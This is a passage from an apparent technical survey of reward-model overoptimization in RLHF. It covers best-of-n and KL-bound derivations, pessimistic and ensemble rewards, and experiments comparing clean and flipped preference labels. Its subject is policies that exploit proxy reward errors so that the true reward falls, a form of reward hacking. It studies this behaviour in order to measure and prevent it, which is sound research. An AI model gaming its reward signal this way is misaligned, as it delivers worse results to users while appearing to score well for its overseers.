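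Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose that every prompt has three possible answers with gold rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and that the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. One strategy is to always give the middle answer. Another gives the best answer to half the prompts and the worst answer to the other half. If the policy cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, switching from the first strategy to the second raises its average proxy score from 1 to 1.5 but lowers its average gold score from 0.9 to 0.5. No label would reveal this problem, because the proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly.

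### Selecting for error

The linear proxy's error was systematic, but errors can also be random, with some responses scoring too high and others too low. In the simplest model, the proxy score is P = X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is an independent error with mean zero. Optimization selects for high P, which can come from high X or high Z.

To find out how much of it comes from X, let μ be the mean of X and write

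X − μ = k(P − μ) + e, with k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This choice of k makes the remainder e uncorrelated with P. If X and Z are both normally distributed, uncorrelated also means independent, so e averages zero whatever the value of P. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score p is then

E[X | P = p] = μ + k(p − μ)

If the error has the same variance as the gold score, k is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to score 2 points above average on the gold score. The gap between the two scores grows with optimization, but the gold score keeps rising because k is positive.

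The same model gives the results of best-of-n. When gold scores are normal with standard deviation s, the best of n responses is on average s·E_n above the mean, where E_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. No way of selecting from n samples can achieve a larger average gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that E_n is at most √(2 log n) and approaches it as n grows. Selecting by P instead of X gives a gain of √k · s·E_n, so when k is one half, the policy gets 71% of the best possible gain at every n.

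| n | Proxy gain (in units of s) | Gold gain | Best possible gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The derivation does not require Z to come from the labels. Two proxies trained on different samples of noise-free comparisons would give somewhat different scores to the same new response, because neither sample fully determines that score. This estimation error can serve as Z even if no rater contradicted another. It may not be independent of the gold score, so the formula is only a guide.

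Gao and colleagues derive the formula for normally distributed errors, and an approximate version for small bounded errors, but conclude that it cannot explain their curves. If the errors it describes were the only ones, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but in their experiment the gold score eventually fell. They think the fall and the constant b in their fitted laws come mostly from errors on responses unlike the training data.

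Noise that breaks the formula's assumptions can be enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose that a glitch adds an enormous bonus to a random 1% of responses, and that the proxy is otherwise perfect. With few samples, usually none has the glitch, and best-of-n picks a good response. With 200 samples, usually one to three have it, and best-of-n picks the best of those. The average gold gain is about 1.5 standard deviations at n = 25, falls to 0.8 at n = 200, and returns to 1.5 at n = 1,000, when around ten responses have the glitch. Wahi lists four patterns from earlier theoretical work on best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

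### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

The number of comparisons limits the gain of any policy, including one that makes perfect use of them. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the average gold score of the chosen responses, minus the average for a policy that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. The other symbols are:

- s, the standard deviation of the gold score across responses;
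- K, the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, in nats;
- M, the number of comparisons;
- p, the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt at hand, which stands in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

The theorem assumes that gold scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing the scores. The first assumption is only roughly true. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution of gold scores had a longer tail on the low side.

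The proof bounds the gain in two ways and uses the smaller bound. One bound comes from the divergence, through a standard inequality for relative entropy that gives gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, so the gain is at most s√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an unlabeled response brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to the current prompt. A policy that knew all their gold scores could do no better than pick the best, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most s√(2 log m) above the mean. Adding 1 to 2pM accounts for the option of picking none of them.

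If every response is a possible answer to every prompt (p = 1) and there is no limit on how far the policy can move, the ceiling is 3.77s with 600 comparisons and 5.16s with 300,000. Using 500 times as many labels therefore raises it by 37%. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the ceiling is 2.26s with 600 comparisons and 4.17s with 300,000.

The ceiling is the same for noise-free and noisy labels, because the proof depends only on how many responses the comparisons involve. It would hold even if raters reported exact gold scores. Noisy labels may still leave a policy further below the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues address this problem by constructing a dataset that comes close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses, which is 34 for M = 600 comparisons and 774 for M = 300,000, and compare each pair once. Noise-free labels then give a complete ranking. With random Bradley–Terry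 labels, they rank the responses by their share of wins, and the expected loss from ranking mistakes goes to zero as M grows. With enough comparisons and a large enough K, both kinds of label get within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. With few comparisons, the guarantee for noisy labels can be much weaker, by an amount that depends on the noise.

### When a plateau becomes a decline

A ceiling on the gain explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. On average, optimizing the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proofs never lowers the gold score. This proxy scores each response by its posterior mean, which is its average gold score across all the gold rewards still possible given the labels. For any policy that relies only on the labels, the expected gold score then equals the expected proxy score, so raising one raises the other by the same amount. A response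 that nobody compared gets the average score, so optimization doesn't push the policy towards it. Once the policy has gained all it can from the labels, further optimization leaves the expected gold score unchanged.

Aouad and colleagues warn that letting K grow faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. That may well be true of trained reward models, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which guarantees a gain for every K.

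The gold score can decline on average only if the proxy also gives some responses higher scores than the labels justify, as the linear proxy does at x = 8. Real reward models can easily do this, because training adjusts their scores on the labelled responses and nothing in the logistic loss pulls the score of an unfamiliar response back towards the average.

Even the posterior mean only protects against a decline on average. Suppose a developer believes that the gold reward for a response of length x is equally likely to be x or x − x²/8, and that no response can be longer than 8. Noise-free labels for lengths from 0 to 3 fit both formulas and leave the odds unchanged, so the posterior mean is x − x²/16. This rises until x = 8, where it equals 4, the average of the two possible rewards, 8 and 0. But if the second formula is true, a policy that reaches x = 8 has gone past the peak and lost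 everything it gained. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove this risk, because a mistaken belief about length affects every prompt in the same direction, while independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

### Rare errors and average accuracy

A proxy can be very accurate on average and still fail, because optimization seeks out the responses on which it is wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a lower bound for how bad this can get with best-of-n. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting policy's responses, then in the worst case best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least

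0.95 · ε · √(n/32)

The bound grows with n because n samples can include responses too rare to affect the average error much. Suppose the starting policy gives a particular response with probability 3/n. The proxy can overrate that response by ε√(n/3) without pushing the root-mean-square error above ε, yet a batch of n samples contains it about 95% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is 0.017 at n = 100 and 0.17 at n = 10,000. This is a worst case, in which the error falls on exactly the wrong response. Most reward models will do better, but measuring their average error cannot confirm this.

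The length example behaves the same way. Suppose the starting policy writes responses with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 3, except for one in 100,000, which has length 8. A training set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses and has a 98% chance of including no long ones, in which case the linear proxy fits every label. The average gold score is 1.13 for a random response and 1.86 for the response the proxy ranks highest out of 1,000. With 60,000 samples per prompt, a long response appears 45% of the time and the proxy always ranks it first, so the average drops to 1.03, which is worse than not optimizing.

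### Cautious rewards

If failures come from scores that the data do not justify, a developer could train the policy against a deliberately low estimate of the reward wherever data are sparse. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this approach, called pessimism, can succeed where the standard approach, maximum likelihood, fails. Maximum likelihood here means minimizing the pairwise logistic loss.

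Their example has four responses. The gold reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second. (A third feature is zero for all four and plays no part.)

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B and one is between B and C. Labels are random, so B wins that one comparison 27% of the time even though C is better. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy can choose A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n gets, because all the extra comparisons are about the second feature.

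The pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the least favourable of them. A and B then look risky because the data provide little information about the first feature. D looks safe, even though nobody compared it with anything, because the comparisons of A with B measure the second feature well. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

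Zhu and colleagues connect their theorem to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, but the failure in the proof depends on a wrong label, and the 2022 experiment had none. With noise-free labels, C beats B, A beats B, and maximum likelihood correctly picks D. The example can still fail without noise if the comparison between B and C is removed. The remaining labels are all correct but leave the first weight undetermined, so a reward model that happened to make it positive would fit them perfectly and rank A first. Poor coverage is therefore enough to cause the failure, even without a wrong label.

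In the length example, caution sacrifices little gold reward. Among the curves that start with a slope of 1 and fit the noise-free labels from 0 to 3, the least favourable peaks at 3. A policy optimized against only this curve would stop at x = 3 and earn a gold reward of 1.875, compared with 2 at the true peak.

Pessimism is harder to apply to a neural network, because a developer cannot list all the rewards that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest a penalty for leaving the starting policy as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. In the 2022 experiment, however, the penalty did no better than stopping early. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) supports the idea with a theoretical analysis, which finds that RLHF can be guaranteed to perform well even if the data cover only some of the possible responses, provided that the reward model's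 outputs have a fixed limit. The limit matters because, if scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy under a penalty of strength β can make any response at most exp(2R/β) times more probable than under the starting policy. There is no such bound for a proxy whose score grows without limit, like the linear one.

A small experiment in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* tested a cautious approach on labels from a perfectly aligned annotator. It had eight prompts and eight responses, with one correct response for each prompt. For each prompt, the annotator preferred the correct response to two others picked at random, giving 16 of the 224 possible comparisons. For each prompt, five of the eight responses were never compared. The resulting reward model was far from correct, and so was the policy trained against it with PPO. The paper attributes this to insufficient coverage and disturbances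 during training, but doesn't test the two separately.

The researchers then trained three more reward models from different random seeds and optimized a weighted mix of the original model's score and the lowest score from the other three. This time PPO found the optimal policy. The experiment is tiny, and the paper shows its results in a diagram without reporting how often either outcome occurred. Still, the policy failed in one run and succeeded in the other even though the annotator was equally consistent in both.

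## Experiments that compare clean labels with noisy ones

Overoptimization can happen without label noise, but noise could still make it more likely or more severe. Researchers have tested this by training reward models on clean and noisy labels and then optimizing a policy against each model. In two of the experiments, the policy kept improving with clean labels but eventually got worse with noisy ones. This is the strongest evidence that rater agreement gives some information about the risk of failure, but two other experiments make it harder to interpret.

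### Declines that appeared only with flipped labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models stand in for human raters. The policy was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised training on 10,000 demonstrations. The reward models started from the same network and learned from comparisons on another 10,000 instructions.

In their experiment, 13 simulated annotators labelled the comparisons instead of a gold reward model. Each annotator was a different prompt to GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels at random. To measure true quality, they had the same annotators compare the policy's responses with Davinci003's, this time without flips, and used the policy's win rate in place of the gold score.

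With these labels, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. The same happened when human crowdworkers supplied the labels and judged the results. But when both the labels and the judgments came from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate rose without falling. This held for PPO, for best-of-n and for expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on responses that best-of-n selected.

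Unlike the other labels, the GPT-4 labels had no added flips and came from one annotator instead of 13. To separate the effects of these two differences, Dubois and colleagues ran best-of-n with every combination.

| Annotators | Added flips | Win rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | No | Keeps rising |
| Pool of 13 | No | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 prompt | Yes | Seems to fall eventually |
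| Pool of 13 | Yes | Falls most clearly |

So the flips mattered much more than the number of annotators. The researchers also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Overoptimization appeared at 25% and generally got worse as the rate increased. They made 25% the simulator's standard setting because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization. Citing the simulator as evidence that real raters are noisy enough to cause overoptimization would therefore be circular.

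Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Two Minds Better Than One*, using PPO and a fixed gold model. Their gold model was a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and their proxies had 3 billion parameters. They trained one proxy on clean labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The gold score kept rising in the clean run but declined late in training in the noisy run.

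The reported win rates also differ widely, at 74.3% for the clean policy and 48.7% for the noisy one. These add up to 123%, so 74.3% can't be the share of prompts on which the clean policy beat the noisy one. Presumably both win rates are against a common opponent.

The noisy policy also moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. It had therefore undergone more optimization than the clean policy after the same number of training steps, which may explain some of its decline. The researchers plot the gold score and the divergence separately over training. Plotting one against the other would show whether the noisy proxy was also worse at equal divergence.

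### How clean the clean labels were

Annotators in *AlpacaFarm* still disagreed often in the runs without flips. Dubois and colleagues measured this by drawing one label and comparing it with the majority of three others. For the pool of 13 annotators without flips, the two differed 26% of the time.

To compare this figure with a flip rate, suppose that each label is independently wrong with probability e. The majority of three labels is wrong with probability

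m = 3e² − 2e³

and a fourth label differs from the majority whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m

Solving for e gives a rough equivalent flip rate for each source of labels.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with majority | Equivalent flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 8% |
| Pool of 13, no added flips | 26% | 20% |
| Human crowdworkers | 35% | 27% |
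| Pool of 13, 25% flipped | 43% | 34% |

The last row provides a check on the method. If 20% of the pool's labels are wrong and the researchers flip a random 25% of all labels, the share of wrong labels becomes 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 35%, which is almost exactly the figure in the table. Even the GPT-4 prompt was not perfectly consistent, although it ran at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the choice of words. Its verdicts may have varied because the simulator shuffles the order in which an annotator sees the two responses.

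The pool without flips was therefore about as inconsistent as a perfect annotator with 20% of its labels flipped, and best-of-n against the resulting reward model still showed no decline. Adding flips raised the equivalent rate to about 34%, and a decline appeared. This is evidence that more noise makes failure more likely, but it doesn't compare perfect agreement with disagreement.

It is also unclear how clean the labels were in the experiment by Zhang, Jing and colleagues. They say the OpenAssistant model scored the policy's responses, but not that it labelled the training comparisons. They trained the reward models for their other PPO experiments on HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset in which an automatic detector flagged 39% of labels as likely errors. If they used the same data here, the "clean" labels would have contradicted the OpenAssistant model fairly often, and the noisy labels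 would have done so even more often.

Dubois and colleagues also asked human crowdworkers to judge policies that had learned from different labels, again by comparing their responses with Davinci003's.

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No PPO | 44% |
| PPO, pool of 13 with 25% flipped | 43% |

Of the two simulated sources, GPT-4 was more consistent and produced a clearly better policy, while training on the noisy pool brought no improvement over the starting policy. The best policy, however, was trained on human labels, which were much less consistent than GPT-4's. This is probably because the human labels contained more random error but reflected what the human judges wanted, whereas GPT-4 consistently preferred something slightly different. The researchers tuned the human and simulated runs separately, including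 the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the labels may not explain the whole five-point gap.

### Failures without any flipped labels

Coste and colleagues tested clean and noisy labels in the same setup. A gold model supplied the labels, so the clean condition was noise-free. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences. The researchers trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five passes through 46,000 comparisons. For the noisy condition, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

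Each condition had five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The seed determined the order of the training data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. With noise-free labels and 44 million parameters, some proxies overoptimized under best-of-n and others did not. They had the same labels, size and amount of optimization, so the difference was due to chance in training.

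Validation loss did not predict which proxies were robust. The proxy with the highest loss was robust, while others with lower losses failed. The losses were close together, so a large difference might still matter, but the result is evidence against the hypothesis that proxies with equal loss are equally robust.

When Coste and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues, they deliberately flipped 25% of the labels because they found overoptimization "difficult to observe" otherwise. They could draw at most 12,500 samples per prompt, and within that range overoptimization was easier to see with noisy labels than with clean ones. Their results contradict the claim that full agreement rules out failure but support the weaker claim that more agreement goes with less failure.

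### What ensembles gain with and without noise

The main purpose of the study was to test whether several proxies are safer than one. Coste and colleagues combined the five proxies' scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

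The mean gives no special protection against a single proxy that greatly overrates a response. The other two are practical versions of the cautious rewards that pessimistic methods use, because they lower the score wherever the proxies disagree.

Under best-of-n, neither cautious method overoptimized, with or without label noise. Optimizing the mean led to overoptimization only with noisy labels. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the single proxies' average by up to about 30% with noise-free labels and by up to about 75% with 25% noise.

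Ensembles' percentage improvement over single proxies is more than twice as large with noisy labels, but this doesn't show that ensembles help more than twice as much. The single proxies did worse with noisy labels, so the same absolute improvement would be a larger percentage. The share of prompts on which an ensemble's response beat a single proxy's response changes much less.

| Ensemble (44-million-parameter proxies) | Best-of-n, noise-free | Best-of-n, 25% noise | PPO, noise-free | PPO, 25% noise |
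|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Worst case | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Label noise raises the ensembles' win rates by one to three percentage points. The ensembles had most of their advantage even with perfectly consistent labels, which suggests that they mainly correct errors that noise did not cause. However, win rates don't measure how much better the winning response is, so they would not reveal a few prompts on which a single proxy failed badly.

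The ensembles' advantage also varied with proxy size. With 25% noise and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, ensembles won 71 to 74% of the best-of-n comparisons. Larger proxies can memorize more wrong labels over five passes, which might explain why single proxies did so badly. The published win rates for this size cover only noisy labels, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from noise.

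PPO was harder to control than best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of strength 0.01 to either cautious method prevented it and lowered the gold score only slightly. With a single proxy and 25% noise, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger, which lowered the gold score a lot. At 25% noise, the ensembles also remained stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

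Coste and colleagues measured the effect of noise more directly by tracking the variance between the five proxies' scores for the same response during PPO. With noise-free labels, the variance started small and almost tripled while the policy optimized the mean score. With 25% noise, it started much higher, so the scores were less certain from the beginning, but it grew by a similar factor of about 2.5.

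The variance probably grows because coverage is poor. As the policy moves away from the labelled responses, the proxies have to extrapolate, and each does so differently. Measuring rater agreement cannot reveal this, because the labels were just as consistent at the end of training as at the start. Penalizing the variance worked well, and in the noisy condition the uncertainty-weighted method limited the growth to about 20%.

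### Noise that is concentrated on close comparisons

In these experiments, every label had the same probability of being flipped, however obvious the better response was. For their noisy condition, Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, using the gold scores of the two responses. Most of the wrong labels therefore fell on pairs with similar gold scores, where the choice matters little.

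This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, more than the 25% at which overoptimization appeared in *AlpacaFarm*. Two raters who labelled this way would agree on between 55% and 66% of comparisons, depending on how the errors are spread. People typically agree at a rate near the top of that range or above it.

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that Nvidia had trained as a reward model. For proxies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers repeated the training with the same initial weights, comparisons, comparison order and test responses, so that only the labels differed. They trained each proxy on every comparison once and evaluated the results on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

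They used two optimization methods. One was ordinary best-of-n, up to n = 8,192 or about 8 nats. The other, exponential tilting, gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to

exp(proxy score / β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with such a penalty would reach if it worked perfectly, without the cost of training a new policy for each setting.

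With random labels, the peak gold score still grew with √(log M) for M comparisons, but this law explained about 95 to 96% of the variation, compared with about 99% for noise-free labels. For the smaller proxy with random labels, plain log M fitted slightly better, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the fit was looser with random labels because noise takes more comparisons to average out.

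The similar fits show only that noise preserved the shape of the relationship. The researchers estimated the law's two constants separately for each condition, so noise could lower every peak without worsening the fit. The law describes the highest gold score up to n = 8,192, so it doesn't distinguish a proxy whose gold score is still rising at that point from one whose gold score peaked earlier and then collapsed. The fits therefore can't show whether clean labels prevent a decline.

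With a third of the labels wrong, additional comparisons still raised the best achievable gold score, and the rate of improvement followed the same pattern as with perfect labels. This result counts against the idea that noisy labels are useless beyond some level of disagreement.

### Ranking accuracy under flipped labels

Far fewer studies of label noise measure overoptimization than measure how often a reward model picks the preferred response from a fixed pair. Tests on fixed pairs are easy to run because they don't involve a policy. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained standard reward models with 3 billion parameters on three preference datasets after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

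| Training data | Test data | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

How much accuracy a reward model loses when labels are flipped depends heavily on the data. The model trained on HH-RLHF lost only two points on RewardBench when the researchers flipped 40% of its labels. Skywork-Reward, a dataset of 80,000 carefully selected comparisons, gave by far the best model without flips, but flipping 20% of its labels lowered the score by more than 14 points. There is no general rule that accuracy holds up until a particular flip rate.

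The reason accuracy can survive so many flips is that random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose the more polite of two responses wins with probability q when no labels are flipped. With flip rate e, the probability becomes

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(q − 1/2)

This is on the same side of 50% as q whenever e is below 50%. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model would still learn that politeness is good.

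With limited comparisons, the weaker signal is harder to detect. The number of labels needed to detect a weak tendency grows with the inverse square of its size, so flipping a share e of the labels is roughly like keeping only a fraction (1 − 2e)² of them. That fraction is 36% at a flip rate of 20%, 25% at a rate of 25%, and 4% at a rate of 40%. For two raters who each err at rate e, kappa also equals (1 − 2e)², so under these assumptions it is roughly the fraction of labels that remains useful after noise.

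The approximation only works for random flips, because more labels don't correct a mistake that raters share.

Another result from the same paper supports the view that reward models mostly learn the correct preferences despite random flips. After flipping 40% of the labels, Zhang, Jing and colleagues picked out the 40% of training comparisons on which a standard reward model had the highest loss. Of these, 78% had flipped labels, compared with the 40% expected from a random selection. A model that had memorized its labels would have had a low loss on every comparison. This is some evidence against memorization as the main way noise does harm, although the model may still have memorized some wrong labels.

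The paper proposes using this for filtering. Two reward models train side by side, and each learns only from the comparisons that the other fits most easily. At a flip rate of 20%, the method raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 74.2%. With no added flips, it still raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.9%. Either the original labels already contained many errors, or the method also helps in ways unrelated to noise, such as by removing comparisons too close to teach the model much.

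In a related test, the researchers trained one reward model on all of HH-RLHF and another on the half with the lowest average loss. A policy trained with the second model did better. This result supports discarding doubtful labels, but the test measured the policy's final quality, not whether the true reward fell during optimization.

Accuracy does not reliably predict how much damage noise will do later. On RewardBench, the HH-RLHF model lost little accuracy even at a 40% flip rate, yet in the PPO experiment 30% flips turned a steady rise into a late decline. The two experiments may have used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

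### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree mainly about whether a decline occurs with clean labels. Neither Dubois and colleagues nor Zhang, Jing and colleagues saw one without added label flips, but Coste and colleagues saw one for some proxies, and Gao and colleagues saw one regularly.

| | Dubois and colleagues | Zhang, Jing and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
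|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | Win rate according to simulated annotators | Gold model, 6.9 billion parameters | Gold model, 7 billion | Gold model, 70 billion |
| Proxy parameters | 7 billion | 3 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Comparisons | 10,000 | Not stated | 46,000 | 600 to 300,000 |
| Noise | 17.5%, 25% or 35% random flips | 30% random flips | 25% or 35% random flips | Bradley–Terry, 33.6% of labels changed |
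| Optimization | Best-of-n (n = 1,024 by default), PPO | PPO | Best-of-n (n up to 12,500), PPO | Best-of-n (n up to 8,192), tilting |
| Clean labels | No decline | No decline | Some single proxies decline | Peak grows with √(log M) |
| Noisy labels | Decline from 25% flips | Late decline | Decline easier to observe | Same law, looser fit |

Some experiments may have stopped before the gold score began to decline. The default of n = 1,024 in *AlpacaFarm* corresponds to 5.9 nats, compared with 8.4 nats for Coste and colleagues and 10 for Gao and colleagues. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the 2022 law for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, so an experiment that stopped at n = 1,024 would show only improvement. If noise raised b to 0.3, the peak would move to 2.8 nats, or about 43 samples, and by n = 1,024 the gold score would have fallen by a fifth from its peak.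 The experiment would then seem to show that noise causes overoptimization, when noise only made it happen sooner.

Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing a decline with clean labels, which fits this explanation well. The explanation is less convincing for PPO, which usually moves a policy much further than best-of-n does, because Dubois and colleagues saw no decline with GPT-4 labels under PPO either. However, they used a small KL penalty, which may have limited how far the policy moved. Continuing the clean runs for longer would settle the question, but neither of the studies that found no decline reports doing so.

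Both studies that saw no decline with clean labels used fairly large proxies, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The clean-label failures that Coste and colleagues describe involved proxies with 44 million parameters, about 160 times smaller than the gold model. Experiments by Gao and colleagues directly support an effect of size, since larger proxies overoptimized less when the labels stayed the same.

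The proxy's absolute size may matter more than its size relative to the gold model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but it is almost certainly far larger than the 7-billion-parameter proxy in *AlpacaFarm*, and optimizing against that proxy still caused no visible decline in quality as judged by GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a proxy can easily imitate the verdicts from a single prompt because they vary so little.

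**Amount of data.** The number of comparisons can't explain the conflict by itself. More comparisons should make a decline less likely, but Coste and colleagues saw a decline with clean labels using 46,000 comparisons, while Dubois and colleagues saw none using 10,000.

The amount of data may still explain why noise is harmful within each study. If random flips act like a loss of data, the 46,000 comparisons with 25% noise were equivalent to about 11,500 clean ones, and the 10,000 comparisons in *AlpacaFarm* to about 2,500. Gao and colleagues found that less data leads to more overoptimization even when every label is correct, so the harm from noise would need no separate explanation. This is still conjecture, but it's easy to test. A proxy trained on 2,500 clean comparisons should overoptimize about as much as one trained on 10,000 comparisons with 25% flipped. Coste and colleagues varied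 the amount of data both with and without noise, as this test requires, but they did so to compare ensembles with single proxies.

A drop of one or two percentage points in *AlpacaFarm*'s win rates would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the rates come from 805 instructions and have a standard error of about 1.8 points. In the GPT-4 condition, the same annotator supplied the labels and judged the results. That is reasonable if GPT-4's preferences are treated as the true reward, as a gold model's are in other experiments, but the lack of a decline then doesn't show whether people would have liked the responses.

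Random flips may be worse than an equal number of errors concentrated on close comparisons. A flip on an obvious pair trains the proxy to prefer a terrible response to a good one, whereas an error on a close pair hardly matters. The pool of 13 annotators in *AlpacaFarm* probably made most of its errors on close pairs, and it caused no decline. The Bradley–Terry labels of Aouad and colleagues largely preserved the benefits of more data.

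Neither result isolates the effect of the type of noise. The pool without flips was less noisy overall than the pool with flips, and Aouad and colleagues did not test random flips. To isolate that effect, an experiment would have to flip the same share of labels in both ways, for instance 33.6% at random and 33.6% by Bradley–Terry draws, and optimize equally far against both proxies. If the random flips did more damage, two datasets with the same average flip rate would carry different risks. Raw agreement would be an unreliable way to tell them apart, because concentrating the errors on close pairs would raise it from 55% to at most 66%.

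## Measurements that track failure when agreement is fixed

Datasets with equal rater agreement can lead to quite different results, so predicting failure requires other measurements. The main candidates are a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, the disagreement between reward models trained on the same labels, and the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses. A developer can compute all three before optimizing a policy. They help predict failure here only if they distinguish good runs from bad ones when agreement stays the same.

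### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure because it only requires keeping some labelled pairs out of training. It is closely related to validation loss, which Gao and colleagues had hoped would predict robustness.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy forecasts the outcome. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers computed the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

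share achieved = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* is a policy optimized the same way against the gold model.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. The PPO figure is also uncertain, because an appendix reports 0.48 for the same reward models, again without a KL penalty.

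These correlations probably overstate what accuracy adds to agreement, because flipping labels both lowers accuracy and harms the policy. In another appendix, Wen and colleagues added no flips and varied either the size of the reward model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, or the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when they varied the data than when they varied the size.

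They also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed error. In that case the gold score rises by a fixed fraction k of the rise in the proxy score. Wen and colleagues solved the relationship numerically, but it has a closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√k)/π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to k = 0.5, and 90% to k = 0.90. Real proxies did not behave like this. If they had, accuracy would determine how much optimization helps, and the gold score would never fall. The gold score hardly fell for any proxy when one of the ten models was used as gold, but it fell for nearly all of them when another was used, although the accuracies were similar.

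### Errors that a test set does not reach

A likely reason is that optimization moves the policy's responses away from those in the test set, a mismatch that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes.

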